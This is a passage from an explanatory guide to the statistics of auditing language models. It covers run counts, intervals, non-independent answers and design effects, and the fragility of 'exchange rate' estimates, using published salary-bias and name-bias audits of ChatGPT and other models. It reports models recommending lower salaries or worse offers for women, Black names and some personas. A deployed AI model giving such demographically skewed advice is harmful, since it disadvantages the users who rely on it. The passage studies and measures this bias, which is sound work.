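The interval for a mean extends t/√n standard deviations on either side, where t has n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the invented salary audit, Laura's five answers had a mean of $120,000 and a standard deviation of $5,000, so her interval runs from about $113,800 to $126,200. Going from three runs to five halves the width, mainly because t falls from 4.30 to 2.78. Above ten runs, t hardly changes, and the interval narrows mostly because √n grows.

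A standard deviation calculated from only a few runs is a poor estimate of the true one. GraphPad's *The confidence interval of a standard deviation*, an article from a maker of statistics software, gives confidence limits for 3, 5 and 10 runs, and those for 8 and 30 follow from its formula. Each limit is the observed standard deviation times √((n − 1)/χ²), where n is the number of runs and χ² is a percentile of the chi-square distribution, which describes how much sample variances vary by chance. Laura's $5,000 is compatible with a true standard deviation between $3,000 and about $14,000.

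For this reason, small audits can rarely show that a model is more consistent in one arm than in another. With eight runs per arm, one standard deviation must be more than 2.2 times the other for the usual F test to find a difference at the 5% level. With five runs, the ratio must exceed 3.1, and with 30 runs, about 1.45. An auditor who saw standard deviations of 5 and 10 points in two arms of the LessWrong experiment could not conclude that GPT-4o was less consistent in the second.

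Combining arms gives a better estimate of the spread. If all four arms of that experiment had the same true standard deviation, the 32 answers together would estimate it about as well as 29 runs of a single prompt.

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true gap between two arms that a test at the 5% level finds in 80% of experiments. With eight runs per arm, an observed gap has to exceed 1.07 standard deviations to be significant. If the true gap were exactly that large, chance would push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time, so the true gap has to be larger for the test to find it reliably. A close approximation is:

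minimum detectable effect ≈ (t + t₈₀) × s × √(2/n)

The additional multiplier t₈₀ is the 80th percentile of the t distribution. For 14 degrees of freedom it is 0.87, so the detectable effect is (2.14 + 0.87) × 0.5, or about 1.5 standard deviations. If GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 10 points, an audit with eight runs per arm would usually detect an effect of 15 points but would miss an effect of 10 points more than half the time.

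A small audit that detects a small effect overestimates its size. Suppose the true gap between roles is 5 points and the observed standard deviation is 10. With eight answers per role, only an observed gap above 10.7 points is significant, so every significant result is more than twice the true gap.

Each additional run reduces the error by less than the one before. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) took 5,000 ratings of a single image by a language model and drew random subsets of increasing size. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as theory predicts. The paper concludes that about 50 runs are enough for stable means, because the curve is nearly flat after that. But a 1/√n curve has no natural point where it becomes flat. Going from 50 runs to 200 halves the error, just as going from 5 to 20 does. An audit with 50 runs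 per arm can detect a gap of about 0.57 standard deviations, which is not sensitive enough for the gender gaps of 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations that Born and colleagues found in salary advice.

### Answers that do not form a bell curve

The table assumes that the answers are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Models' answers often aren't normally distributed, because they cluster on a few values, many of them round numbers. They can also crowd towards one end of the scale. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%.

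Round numbers alone barely distort the interval for a mean if the answers cover several values. Answers close to the end of a scale are a bigger problem. Three answers of 90%, 95% and 100% have a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so their interval runs from about 83% to 107%, even though no probability can be above 100%.

The interval can fail badly when a rare answer is far from the others. Suppose a model answers 70% in nine runs out of ten and 20% in the other, so its true mean is 65%. The chance that eight runs all give 70% is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The observed standard deviation is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 70%, which excludes the true mean. When the rare answer does appear, the interval almost always includes 65%. The 95% interval therefore includes the true mean only 57% of the time. With 30 runs, the chance of never seeing the rare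 answer drops to 4%.

The interval for the standard deviation is even more sensitive to the shape of the distribution. Its formula assumes that extreme answers occur as often as they would in a bell curve. If a model gives them more or less often than that, adding runs does not correct the resulting error.

### When every answer is the same

An auditor who gets the same number five times might report a standard deviation of zero and treat the answer as fixed. But suppose the model gives some other answer with probability p. The chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with the data at the 95% level:

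p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five identical answers, the model could still give a different answer up to 45% of the time. This limit is 63% for three runs, 31% for eight, 26% for ten and about 10% for 30. From about 30 runs onwards, 3/n is a good approximation of the limit, where n is the number of runs.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same problem in tests that score each answer as right or wrong. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual error bars for large samples. But if a model gets every question right, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width. In the paper's simulations, the 95% intervals from this approach were too narrow in small samples, and even with 100 questions they contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian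 interval, which starts by assuming that all proportions are equally likely.

An auditor can apply both methods to the share of runs that give a particular number. After eight identical answers, the upper limit on the share of other answers is 32% with the Wilson interval and 34% with the Bayesian interval, close to the 31% from the formula above. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed answers, doesn't help here because every sample drawn from eight identical answers is the same.

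The limit on the share of unseen answers also gives a cautious range for the mean. Suppose GPT-4o answered 70% in all eight runs. If unseen answers made up 31% of the total, the true mean would be about 48% if they were all 0% and about 79% if they were all 100%. Such extreme answers are unlikely, but eight identical runs don't rule them out.

Identical answers within each arm can still show a difference between arms. If one arm gives 70% eight times and the other gives 40% eight times, the t interval has zero width, but an auditor can count how often chance would separate the answers this completely. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 answers into two groups of eight, and only two of them put all the 70s in one group and all the 40s in the other. With three runs per arm, two of the 20 possible divisions do so, which is 10%. By this test, three runs per arm cannot reach the 5% level, even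 when the arms don't overlap.

### Why turns in a conversation are not runs

After the 32 separate conversations, the LessWrong author picked the most common probability and asked the question several more times in the same conversation. For both roles, the probability drifted down when the prompt included a request for reassurance and up when it did not. The author suggests that GPT-4o changed its answer because the repetition implied that the user wanted a different number.

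A model generates each answer from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so repeated answers in one conversation depend on each other. The formulas for the standard error and the t interval require independent answers. The dependence can make the answers more varied or more similar than independent answers would be.

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit 30 times in fresh conversations and 30 times within one conversation. In fresh conversations it answered 7 about 70% of the time. Within the single conversation, where its earlier answers were in the context, it gave each digit about equally often. An auditor who counted those 30 turns as 30 runs would conclude that GPT-4o has no favourite digit. For questions that asked for a preference, using a single conversation lowered the share of the most common answer only from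 89% to 68%, and for easy factual questions the share hardly changed.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models' answers were more consistent within a conversation than across conversations. They asked three models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers obeyed basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. In separate conversations, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B. Answers in one conversation can therefore agree because the model matches its earlier answers, so an auditor cannot take their agreement as evidence of low run-to-run variation.

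In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) compared five turns of one conversation with five fresh repeats. The follow-up messages only asked the model to elaborate or explain its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points over the five turns, but by only 0.4 points over the fresh repeats. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant drift. The sample was small, with 15 questions per model in the main comparison. Most of Claude's drift came from the five open-ended questions, on which its confidence fell from about 87% to about 78%.

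Another result in the same study is probably a measurement fault. Gemini's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.327 in the first fresh repeat to 0.005 in the second and stayed near zero. Harshavardhan interprets this as natural improvement from seeing the questions again, but a fresh conversation contains nothing from previous ones, so the order of the runs should make no difference. A trend across fresh runs suggests that the runs were not fresh, that the scoring changed or that the provider changed the model. Auditors can check for such a trend by plotting the answers in the order they collected them.

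Asking for several numbers in a single reply doesn't produce independent runs either. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example with GPT-6.1 Sol. The prompt described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model answered 2% when asked for one number, and 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% when asked for five weighted estimates. The five numbers are in ascending order, like a range set out around a central guess. Their standard deviation of 1.8 points measures the width of that range and doesn't show how much the model's answer would change in a new run.

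Asking a model for several numbers can also change its answers. In one of Jhang's experiments, asking models to attach weights to their estimates raised their average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points.

An auditor who wants to study drift within conversations should treat each conversation as one observation. Eight five-turn conversations provide eight measurements of drift. The LessWrong post appears to describe one continued conversation per condition, or four measurements in total. If each conversation were equally likely to drift up or down, there would be a one in eight chance that both reassuring conversations drifted one way and both others drifted the opposite way. The reported pattern is therefore weak evidence.

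### The most common answer

It is unclear whether the LessWrong author's "nearly 30%" compares the arms' means or their most common answers. With eight runs, this matters because a single run can create a 30-point gap between the most common answers but not between the means. Suppose one arm gives 40% four times, 70% three times and 55% once. Its most common answer is 40%. If one of the 40% runs had given 70% instead, the most common answer would be 70%, but the mean would rise by less than 4 points.

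The most common answer can also hide a real difference:

| Arm | Eight answers (%) | Most common | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 60, 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 80 | 60 | 67.5 |
| B | 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 52.5 |

The most common answer is 60% in both arms, but the means differ by 15 points. Both arms have a standard deviation of about 7.6, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 23 points. An auditor who kept only the most common answers would discard five of the eight answers in each arm and miss a clear effect.

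Wang and colleagues measured this loss when GPT-4o scored pairs of texts without written reasoning. In one benchmark, its most likely scores were tied in 17% of the comparisons. In those cases, the means of the score distributions still agreed with the human preference 72% of the time. The most common answer describes what a typical user receives, but an auditor should report it alongside the mean and the full list of answers.

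### More runs of the same wording

With 8,000 runs per arm instead of eight, the author could measure the effect of reassurance on GPT-4o to within a fraction of a point, but only for these prompts. All the runs with reassurance used the same phrase, "who you are trying to reassure", attached to the same question. The result might have been different if the model had been asked to calm or encourage the audience, or asked about the chance of failure instead of success.

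Suppose the effect of reassurance varies between phrasings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and answers to a single prompt also have a standard deviation of 10 points. If an experiment uses one phrasing and eight runs per arm to estimate the average effect over all phrasings, the standard error is √(10² + 10² × 2/8), or about 11.2 points. With 8,000 runs per arm, the standard error is still about 10.0 points, because all the runs use the same phrasing, and its effect may differ from the average. Splitting the original eight runs per arm evenly between two phrasings would reduce the standard error to about 8.7 points.

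## Salary advice: thousands of answers, far fewer independent observations

An auditor can vary the wording of a prompt and still repeat each version several times. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, did this on a large scale in June 2024. They asked four versions of ChatGPT what the opening offer should be in a salary negotiation at Google. The candidate was always a recent graduate with two years of internships, about to become a "Program Manager II" in the San Francisco Bay Area. They varied the candidate's pronouns (he, she, they or none), university (50 options) and major (19 options), and whether the candidate or the hiring manager was asking.

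Combining all the options gave 4 × 50 × 19 × 2 = 7,600 different prompts. The researchers sent each prompt 13 times to each version, which produced 98,800 answers per version and 395,200 in total, at a cost of $107.60. With this many answers, even tiny differences are statistically significant in a test that treats every answer as independent. But the 13 answers to each prompt share that prompt's peculiarities, and all 7,600 prompts describe the same job at the same company.

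### The gaps in dollars

The table shows average gaps from the version of *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* that the journal PLOS ONE published in 2025. A negative number means the gap is in the opposite direction.

| Gap | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" over "she", candidate asking | $847 | $783 | $1,324 | $809 |
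| "He" over "she", manager asking | $331 | −$339 | $132 | −$551 |
| Harvard over University of Phoenix-Online | $13,741 | $11,443 | $10,742 | $10,333 |
| Computer science over history | $17,854 | $14,979 | $27,922 | $13,439 |
| Candidate asking over manager asking | $4,321 | $13,369 | $22,907 | $22,357 |
| GPT-4o over this version, candidate asking | $34,028 | $30,426 | $20,088 | – |

When the candidate asked, all four versions recommended more for "he" than for "she". The gaps were about 1% of the salary, and all four met the researchers' very strict significance threshold. When the manager asked, none of the four gaps met that threshold.

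The other gaps are many times larger than the gap between "he" and "she". The rows for universities and subjects exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because they compare options near the two ends of long lists. "Xyzzy", a nonsense subject that the researchers included as a check, gives a fairer comparison. Naming it lowered the recommended salary by $849 to $4,432 compared with naming no subject. This effect was larger than the gap between "he" and "she" in every version.

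The prompt conveyed the candidate's gender through a sentence such as "My pronouns are she/her", which the version without pronouns omitted. In the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, adding the sentence raised the recommended salary by $3,118 for "he", $2,335 for "she" and $3,936 for "they". An auditor who had compared only "she" with no pronouns would have concluded that the model favoured women. When both prompts include a pronoun sentence, the recommendation is $783 higher for "he" than for "she".

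Because the models mostly recommended multiples of $5,000, the mean salaries could differ significantly even if most people would get the same advice. In 16 of the 30 significant comparisons between pronouns, the two medians were identical. A statistical test can't determine whether such a gap is acceptable. Geiger and colleagues treat gender as a protected characteristic that should not affect the salary, so they count even a small gap as discrimination.

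The largest gaps were between versions of ChatGPT. GPT-4o came out five weeks after the tested version of GPT-4 and recommended $20,088 more to candidates. At the time, ChatGPT moved free users to GPT-3.5 when they reached their limit for GPT-4o, so a candidate who asked again after the switch would have received advice that was $30,426 lower on average. (The article's text gives a smaller rise from the oldest version to the newest, $20,197 instead of $34,028. The larger figure fits the article's separate results for candidates and managers, so the smaller one is probably a mistake.)

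The effect of naming a particular university also varied between versions. Naming Salish Kootenai College, a tribal college, lowered the recommendation by $4,701 in the oldest version but by only $288 in GPT-4. Naming Rochville University, a diploma mill that the authorities had closed, lowered it by $409 in GPT-4 and by $4,484 in GPT-4o. Results for one version are therefore a poor guide to the next, and Geiger and colleagues called their study "already obsolete after only one month".

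### What counts as one observation

The *unit of analysis* is what an auditor counts as one independent observation. If a model gave the same answer all 13 times it received each prompt, the last 12 answers would add nothing to what the auditor knows about other prompts, and 98,800 answers would count as only 7,600 observations. If the prompt had no influence on the answer, all 98,800 would count as independent observations.

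Real data lie between these extremes. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the total variance in the answers that comes from differences between prompts. With R runs of each prompt and N answers in total, the variance of the overall mean is:

Var(mean) = (s² / N) × (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

Here s is the standard deviation of all the answers. The first factor, s²/N, is the usual formula for independent answers. The second, 1 + (R − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Each answer is correlated with the R − 1 other answers to the same prompt, and each correlation adds ρ to this factor. Dividing N by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

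| ρ | Design effect for 13 runs | What 98,800 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98,800 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 44,900 |
| 0.403 | 5.8 | 16,900 |
| 0.76 | 10.1 | 9,800 |
| 1 | 13 | 7,600 |

Geiger and colleagues do not report ρ, but their results set a lower limit for it. They used a regression to predict each version's answers from the pronouns, the university, the subject and who was asking. These details are the same in all 13 runs of a prompt, so the regression can explain only differences between prompts. It explained 40.3% of the variance for the oldest version and 76% for GPT-4, with the other two in between. The design effect was therefore at least 5.8 for the oldest version and 10.1 for GPT-4. For an estimate of GPT-4's average advice for graduates of this kind, the correct standard error is at least 3.2 times as large as the usual formula gives.

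The article does not report how much the answers to a single prompt varied either, but the same regression gives a rough upper limit. For GPT-4, the variance that it explained has three main parts, in squared dollars:

- **Who was asking:** about 131 million. Half of the answers are centred half the gap above the mean and half are centred the same distance below it, so this is (22,907 / 2)².
- **Subject:** about 60 million, the variance of the 19 effects.
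- **University:** about 5 million, the variance of the 50 effects.

These add up to 196 million, which is 76% of the total, so the total is about 258 million, of which about 62 million is unexplained. The square root of the unexplained part is about $7,900. The run-to-run standard deviation cannot be much higher than this on average, and it may be lower, because the unexplained part also includes any effects of particular combinations, such as history at Harvard. The same calculation gives upper limits of about $6,000 to $10,000 for the other versions.

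Geiger and colleagues call the answers they collected "independent samples" when explaining their choice of tests. To limit false positives from running many tests, they counted a result as significant only if its adjusted p-value was below 0.0005. But a strict threshold does not correct for treating repeats as independent, because with enough repeats of one prompt, an effect specific to that prompt can pass any threshold.

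### What matching cancels

The design effect describes the mean of a set of prompts. The comparison between "he" and "she" is more precise than that, because every "he" prompt has a matching "she" prompt with the same university, subject and person asking. For matched prompts, the variance of the estimated difference is:

Var(difference) = τ²/P + 2σ²/(PR)

P is the number of pairs, R is the number of runs per arm in each pair, and σ is the run-to-run standard deviation. A pair's *true difference* is the difference an auditor would find with unlimited runs, and τ is the standard deviation of true differences across pairs.

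As with Laura and Daniel Bennett, subtracting one prompt's mean from the other's cancels the effects of the university and the subject, which the two prompts share. The result is the pair's true difference plus the run noise in the two means, which has variance σ²/R for each mean. Averaging over P independent pairs divides the variance from both sources by P.

The first term does not depend on R, so extra runs provide no information about pairs outside the audit, just as more runs of the LessWrong prompts would provide none about other phrasings.

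Suppose an audit has 10 pairs, with τ at $2,000 and σ at $5,000:

| Runs per arm in each pair | τ²/P | 2σ²/(PR) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,183 |
| 50 | 400,000 | 100,000 | $707 |
| 500 | 400,000 | 10,000 | $640 |

More runs cannot bring the standard error below $632. An audit with 50 pairs and five runs per arm has a standard error of $529, with half as many answers as the audit in the second row. How an auditor divides a budget between pairs and runs therefore matters, and a later section covers this.

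Without matching, the standard error would be at least three times as large. For GPT-4, differences between universities and subjects alone gave the prompts a standard deviation of about $8,000. If the 10 "he" prompts and the 10 "she" prompts had different universities and subjects, those differences would add 2 × 8,000²/10 to the variance of the difference between their average salaries. With five runs per prompt, the standard error would be about $3,700 or more.

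To calculate the standard error of the mean difference between matched prompts, an auditor can average the runs within each arm, subtract to get one difference per pair, and divide the standard deviation of those differences by √P. The differences already contain both kinds of variation, so the auditor does not have to estimate τ and σ separately.

### Testing the gender gap again

Applying the formula to Geiger and colleagues' data supports their main finding about gender. When the candidate asked, GPT-4 answered 950 pairs of "he" and "she" prompts (50 universities × 19 subjects), with 13 runs per arm. If σ was $7,900, run noise contributed about $100 to the standard error. If the true gap also varied between pairs with a standard deviation of $3,000, the standard error would be about $140. The observed gap of $1,324 is more than nine times that.

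A test that ignored both the repeats and the matching would give almost the same standard error, about $143. Counting repeats as independent understates the error, and ignoring the matching overstates it. The two mistakes roughly cancel here, but an auditor cannot rely on that.

The right unit depends on the claim:

| Claim | Unit of analysis | Number in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 recommends more for "he" than "she" for Harvard history graduates in this job | Run | 13 per arm |
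| GPT-4 does so across universities and subjects in this job | Pair of prompts | 950 |
| Versions of ChatGPT do so in this job | Model version | 4 |
| GPT-4 does so in salary advice generally | Scenario and wording | 1, or 2 if the manager's prompt counts separately |

The audit is weakest on the fourth row. All 950 pairs have the same employer, city, job title and pronoun sentence, so they cannot be used to estimate how much the gap varies between scenarios. Switching from the candidate's prompt to the manager's was enough to remove a consistent gap. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that even subtle changes to the prompt might alter all of their results. Born and colleagues used different prompts in their 2026 audit and found a gap of $2,408 in favour of men, which suggests that the gap can also favour men in other scenarios but that its size varies.

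A claim that extends beyond these four versions can be much less precise, because each version then counts as a single observation. When the candidate asks, the four gaps average $941, with a 95% confidence interval from about $530 to $1,350. When the manager asks, they average −$107, with an interval from about −$760 to $540. Nearly 200,000 answers to the "he" and "she" prompts went into these two intervals. There may be fewer than four independent observations, because one company developed all four versions and they probably share much of their training.

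### Forty first names and two surnames

Names raise a similar problem, because an auditor who compares Emily with Jamal usually wants to learn about a much larger group of names. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) used 40 first names, with 10 each that Americans tend to associate with white women, Black women, white men and Black men. The researchers put each name into 42 prompt templates about purchases, job offers, chess, elections and sports, and ran every combination 100 times, which gave 168,000 answers from a version of GPT-4 released in late 2023. An earlier version of the paper inspired Geiger and colleagues.

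In one test, GPT-4 was asked what to offer for a bicycle, with no details about it. It suggested an average of $226 when the seller had a white man's name and $61 when the seller had a Black woman's name. When the prompt included the bicycle's model, year and a value of $500, the averages for all four groups of names were between $393 and $396.

The gaps in salary offers were smaller and less consistent. For a lawyer with no further details, the average offer was $83,218 for men's names and $79,580 for women's names. Adding the candidate's age and years of experience widened the gap from $3,638 to $5,235. Adding a previous salary of $128,000 reversed it, and women's names got $605 more. For a software developer with no further details, Black names got $1,340 more than white names.

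A difference can be statistically significant without being important. For a software developer who had previously earned $105,000, the average offer was $109,991 for women's names and $109,915 for men's. The 95% confidence intervals ($109,985 to $109,997 and $109,897 to $109,933) do not overlap, but the gap is $76, less than 0.1% of the salary.

These intervals treat every answer as an independent observation, an assumption that can be checked using the bicycle offers. The average for all men's names was $156, with an interval from $150 to $163. But the average was $86 for the 10 Black men's names and $226 for the 10 white men's names. With that split, the averages for the 20 names must have a standard deviation of at least $72. An interval that treated each name as one observation would therefore extend at least $34 on either side of the mean, about five times as far as the published one.

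All 100 answers about Jamal depend on what GPT-4 associates with that name. Even a slight dependence matters with 100 runs. If differences between names make up only 5% of the variance within a group, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and 100 runs of one name provide about as much information as 17 independent answers.

Salinas and colleagues also compared the names individually, which is better evidence than the narrow intervals. They standardised the answers, averaged them for each name over all the scenarios except sports, and found that the answers were systematically worse for Black names and women's names. The result did not come from a few unusual names.

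The surnames are harder to rule out. Every Black first name came with the surname Washington and every white one with Becker, because the researchers considered these the surnames that people most reliably associate with each group. The comparison by race therefore rests on 20 first names per group but only one surname per group. If GPT-4 reacts to "Washington" for some other reason, that reaction affects all 20 names, and neither more runs nor more first names would average it out. The comparison between men and women avoids this problem because each surname appears equally often for both. (Tests from 2026 of how names affect hiring decisions come up in a later section.)

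The two audits also treated missing answers differently. Salinas and colleagues replaced them, only 0.04% of answers, with the median for the same group to avoid the bias that dropping them can cause. Geiger and colleagues dropped refusals, which made up 2.8% of the oldest version's answers to candidates but almost none of the other versions' answers. If the model refused more often for one pronoun, dropping refusals could distort a gap, and a gap of about $1,000 is small enough for this to be worth checking.

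### Thirty runs and two extreme personas

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova and colleagues) extended the salary test to models from four companies. The user applied for a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver, and the prompt added a short description such as "I am a female" or "I am a migrant". The researchers ran each combination 30 times and compared pairs of descriptions within the categories of sex, ethnicity and type of migrant. Of the 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance at the 5% level.

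They then combined the descriptions with the highest average salaries into one persona, a "male Asian expatriate", and those with the lowest into another, a "female Hispanic refugee". The salaries for the two personas differed significantly in 35 of the 40 combinations of job and model.

The second result is weak evidence about typical users, and it does not mean that these models discriminate in 87.5% of cases. The researchers chose the two personas because they were extreme in the earlier results. They collected new answers for the comparison, so a lucky set of earlier runs cannot explain the 35 significant results. The personas also differ in three ways at once, and "expatriate" and "refugee" may suggest different work experience as well as different origins.

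The 40 comparisons are also not independent confirmations, because they all use the same two descriptions, the same wording and the same city. If models associate the word "expatriate" with highly paid corporate transfers, that word can raise the suggested salary for every job and in every model.

The paper proposes its table of significant comparisons as a possible measure of bias. The share of comparisons that are significant depends on both the size of the gaps and the number of runs, so it would rise with more runs even if the models stayed the same. With 30 runs per arm, a true gap of half a standard deviation is significant only about half the time. With 100 runs, it is significant about 94% of the time. The average gap in dollars does not have this problem, since more runs make it more precise without making it systematically larger.

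### One value per entity

An audit with far more data shows how to avoid counting dependent answers as independent. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into thousands of sentences and had 16 models classify each sentence. One sentence described an ambitious policy plan whose funding claims collapsed when partners asked for proof. The right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so a model whose answer changes with the name is relying on more than the text.

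With three languages and four styles of prompt, the audit produced 1.9 billion data points. Elbouanani and colleagues warn that statistical tests on so many points are of no use, because almost everything comes out significant. They processed the data in three steps:

1. For each sentence, they subtracted the average score over all the names and divided by the standard deviation. This removes whatever the sentence does to every name alike, as matching does for a pair of prompts.
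2. They averaged the results for each name over all the relevant sentences and settings, which left one value per politician, country or company.
3. They ran their tests on those values, using a paired test when they compared the same names under two conditions and an unpaired test when they compared two groups of names.

Each politician's value in the overall results is an average of about 800,000 data points, but it counts as one observation. The audit included roughly 200 female and 780 male politicians. If all their data points were independent, a gap between women and men of 0.0002 standard deviations of the single scores would be significant. With one value per politician, the gap has to be about 0.16 standard deviations of those values. The observed gap was 0.99 in favour of women, so it easily passes the stricter test.

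Averaged results still need to be checked for effect size. The newer of two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models showed slightly more bias than the older one (p < 0.01), but the difference was only 0.054 standard deviations, and the researchers classed anything below 0.2 as negligible. If the test used all 2,412 names, a difference of 0.054 would be about 2.7 standard errors from zero, enough for statistical significance.

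The method also assumes that the names are independent, which is only partly true. Politicians from one party or countries in one region may get similar scores for the same reason. A design effect would then apply to names, as it does to repeated runs.

A single average per name can also hide opposite effects. Israel's score was positive in three of the four tasks about countries, averaging 0.149 across those three, but it was −0.427 in the task on judging breaches of international law. Its average over all four tasks is 0.005, which looks like no bias. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore treat the results for each task as their main evidence and use the overall averages only as a summary.

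## Values of lives: a ratio that moved with the wording

Some audits calculate a number that the model never gives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from one country or from another. From these choices they calculated "exchange rates", the number of lives from one group that a model would trade for one life from another. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. Such a ratio can be very inaccurate even when the model's choices hardly change between runs, because the calculation magnifies small errors and different wording can change the choices.

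### From choices to a ratio

Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". For example, one option might save 600 Christians from terminal illness and the other 500 Muslims. The researchers sent most prompts ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour a letter whatever it stands for. If each order counts as a separate prompt, that makes 20 answers per pair. A program chose a subset of the possible pairs to test, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had rarely come up.

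They then estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model favours that outcome over others. They assumed that each utility follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If both variances are 0.5 and μ_x is 0.5 higher than μ_y, the model chooses x in 69% of runs, because Φ(0.5) = 0.69.

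For each group, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people and ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln(1) is zero, b is the utility of saving one person. The slope a describes how strongly utility rises with N. On this curve, going from 10 people to 20 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200.

The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers of people at which two groups have equal utility. If both curves have the same slope, the number of people from group X who are worth one person from group Y is:

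ratio = exp((b_Y − b_X) / a)

Suppose the slope is 0.25 and saving one person from Y has a utility 0.5 higher than saving one person from X. With the variances above, the model would save the person from Y in 69% of runs when the choice is one life against one. This fairly modest preference gives a ratio of exp(2), or 7.4 lives from X to one from Y.

If the slopes differ, the ratio depends on how many people are involved, so a single exchange rate can't describe it. With a slope of 0.30 for X and 0.25 for Y, one person from Y is worth 5.3 people from X, but 100 people from Y are worth 246 from X, or about 2.5 each.

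### How a small error becomes a large one

The exponential makes the ratio very sensitive to both the utility difference and the slope:

| Utility difference | Ratio at slope 0.50 | Ratio at slope 0.25 | Ratio at slope 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 16 | 1,097 |

The utilities in the study ranged from about −3 to 3, so an error of 0.2 is only a thirtieth of the range. At a slope of 0.25, though, an error of that size can make a true ratio of 7.4 come out as 3.3 or 16.

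The columns also show that a model has a small slope when its answers depend little on the number of people, and the same utility difference then produces a huge ratio. If the number had no effect and the model slightly favoured one group, the ratio would be infinite. A large exchange rate alone therefore does not show whether the model strongly favours a group or its answers barely change with the number of lives.

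When the slope is known, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is the standard error of the utility difference divided by the slope. With a utility difference of 0.5, a standard error of 0.1 and a slope of 0.25, the logarithm is 2 with a standard error of 0.4. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.78, which gives an estimated ratio of 7.4 with an interval from 3.4 to 16. The interval for the ratio is not symmetric around the estimate, so an auditor should calculate it on the logarithmic scale and convert only the end points. Uncertainty about the slope widens the interval. To include every source of sampling error, an auditor can use the bootstrap, repeating the whole calculation from utilities to ratio for each resample of the answers.

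One pair of outcomes gives very little information by itself. If a model chooses Y's person in 14 of 20 runs, the Wilson interval for the true share runs from 48% to 85%. With the same slope and variances as before, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to about 68. The published ratios are more precise because the fit combines many comparisons for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded groups whose utilities fitted the logarithmic curve with a mean squared error above 0.05. A fit that just passes still misses individual utilities by about 0.22 (the square root of 0.05), but the curve's own error should be smaller because it averages over several numbers of people.

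In an online discussion of the study, a critic who had rerun the published code noted such errors in the utilities, with the fit sometimes giving $600,000 a higher utility than $800,000. The study's first author replied that comparing every pair mostly puts the sums of money in the right order, and that some swaps between neighbouring values are normal in noisy data. Such swaps do little harm to a ranking of 500 outcomes, but they matter more for exchange rates, because at a slope of 0.25 the utilities of $600,000 and $800,000 would differ by only 0.07.

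### Stating what happens to both groups

The critic objected mainly to the wording. Each option in the original prompt mentions only the people who are saved, so a model could read the options as two pieces of news and choose the better news, without assuming that the people in the other option die. The critic therefore added the deaths to each option. In one, 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and in the other, 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die.

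The ratios for GPT-4o shrank considerably:

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Both outcomes stated |
|---|---|---|
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

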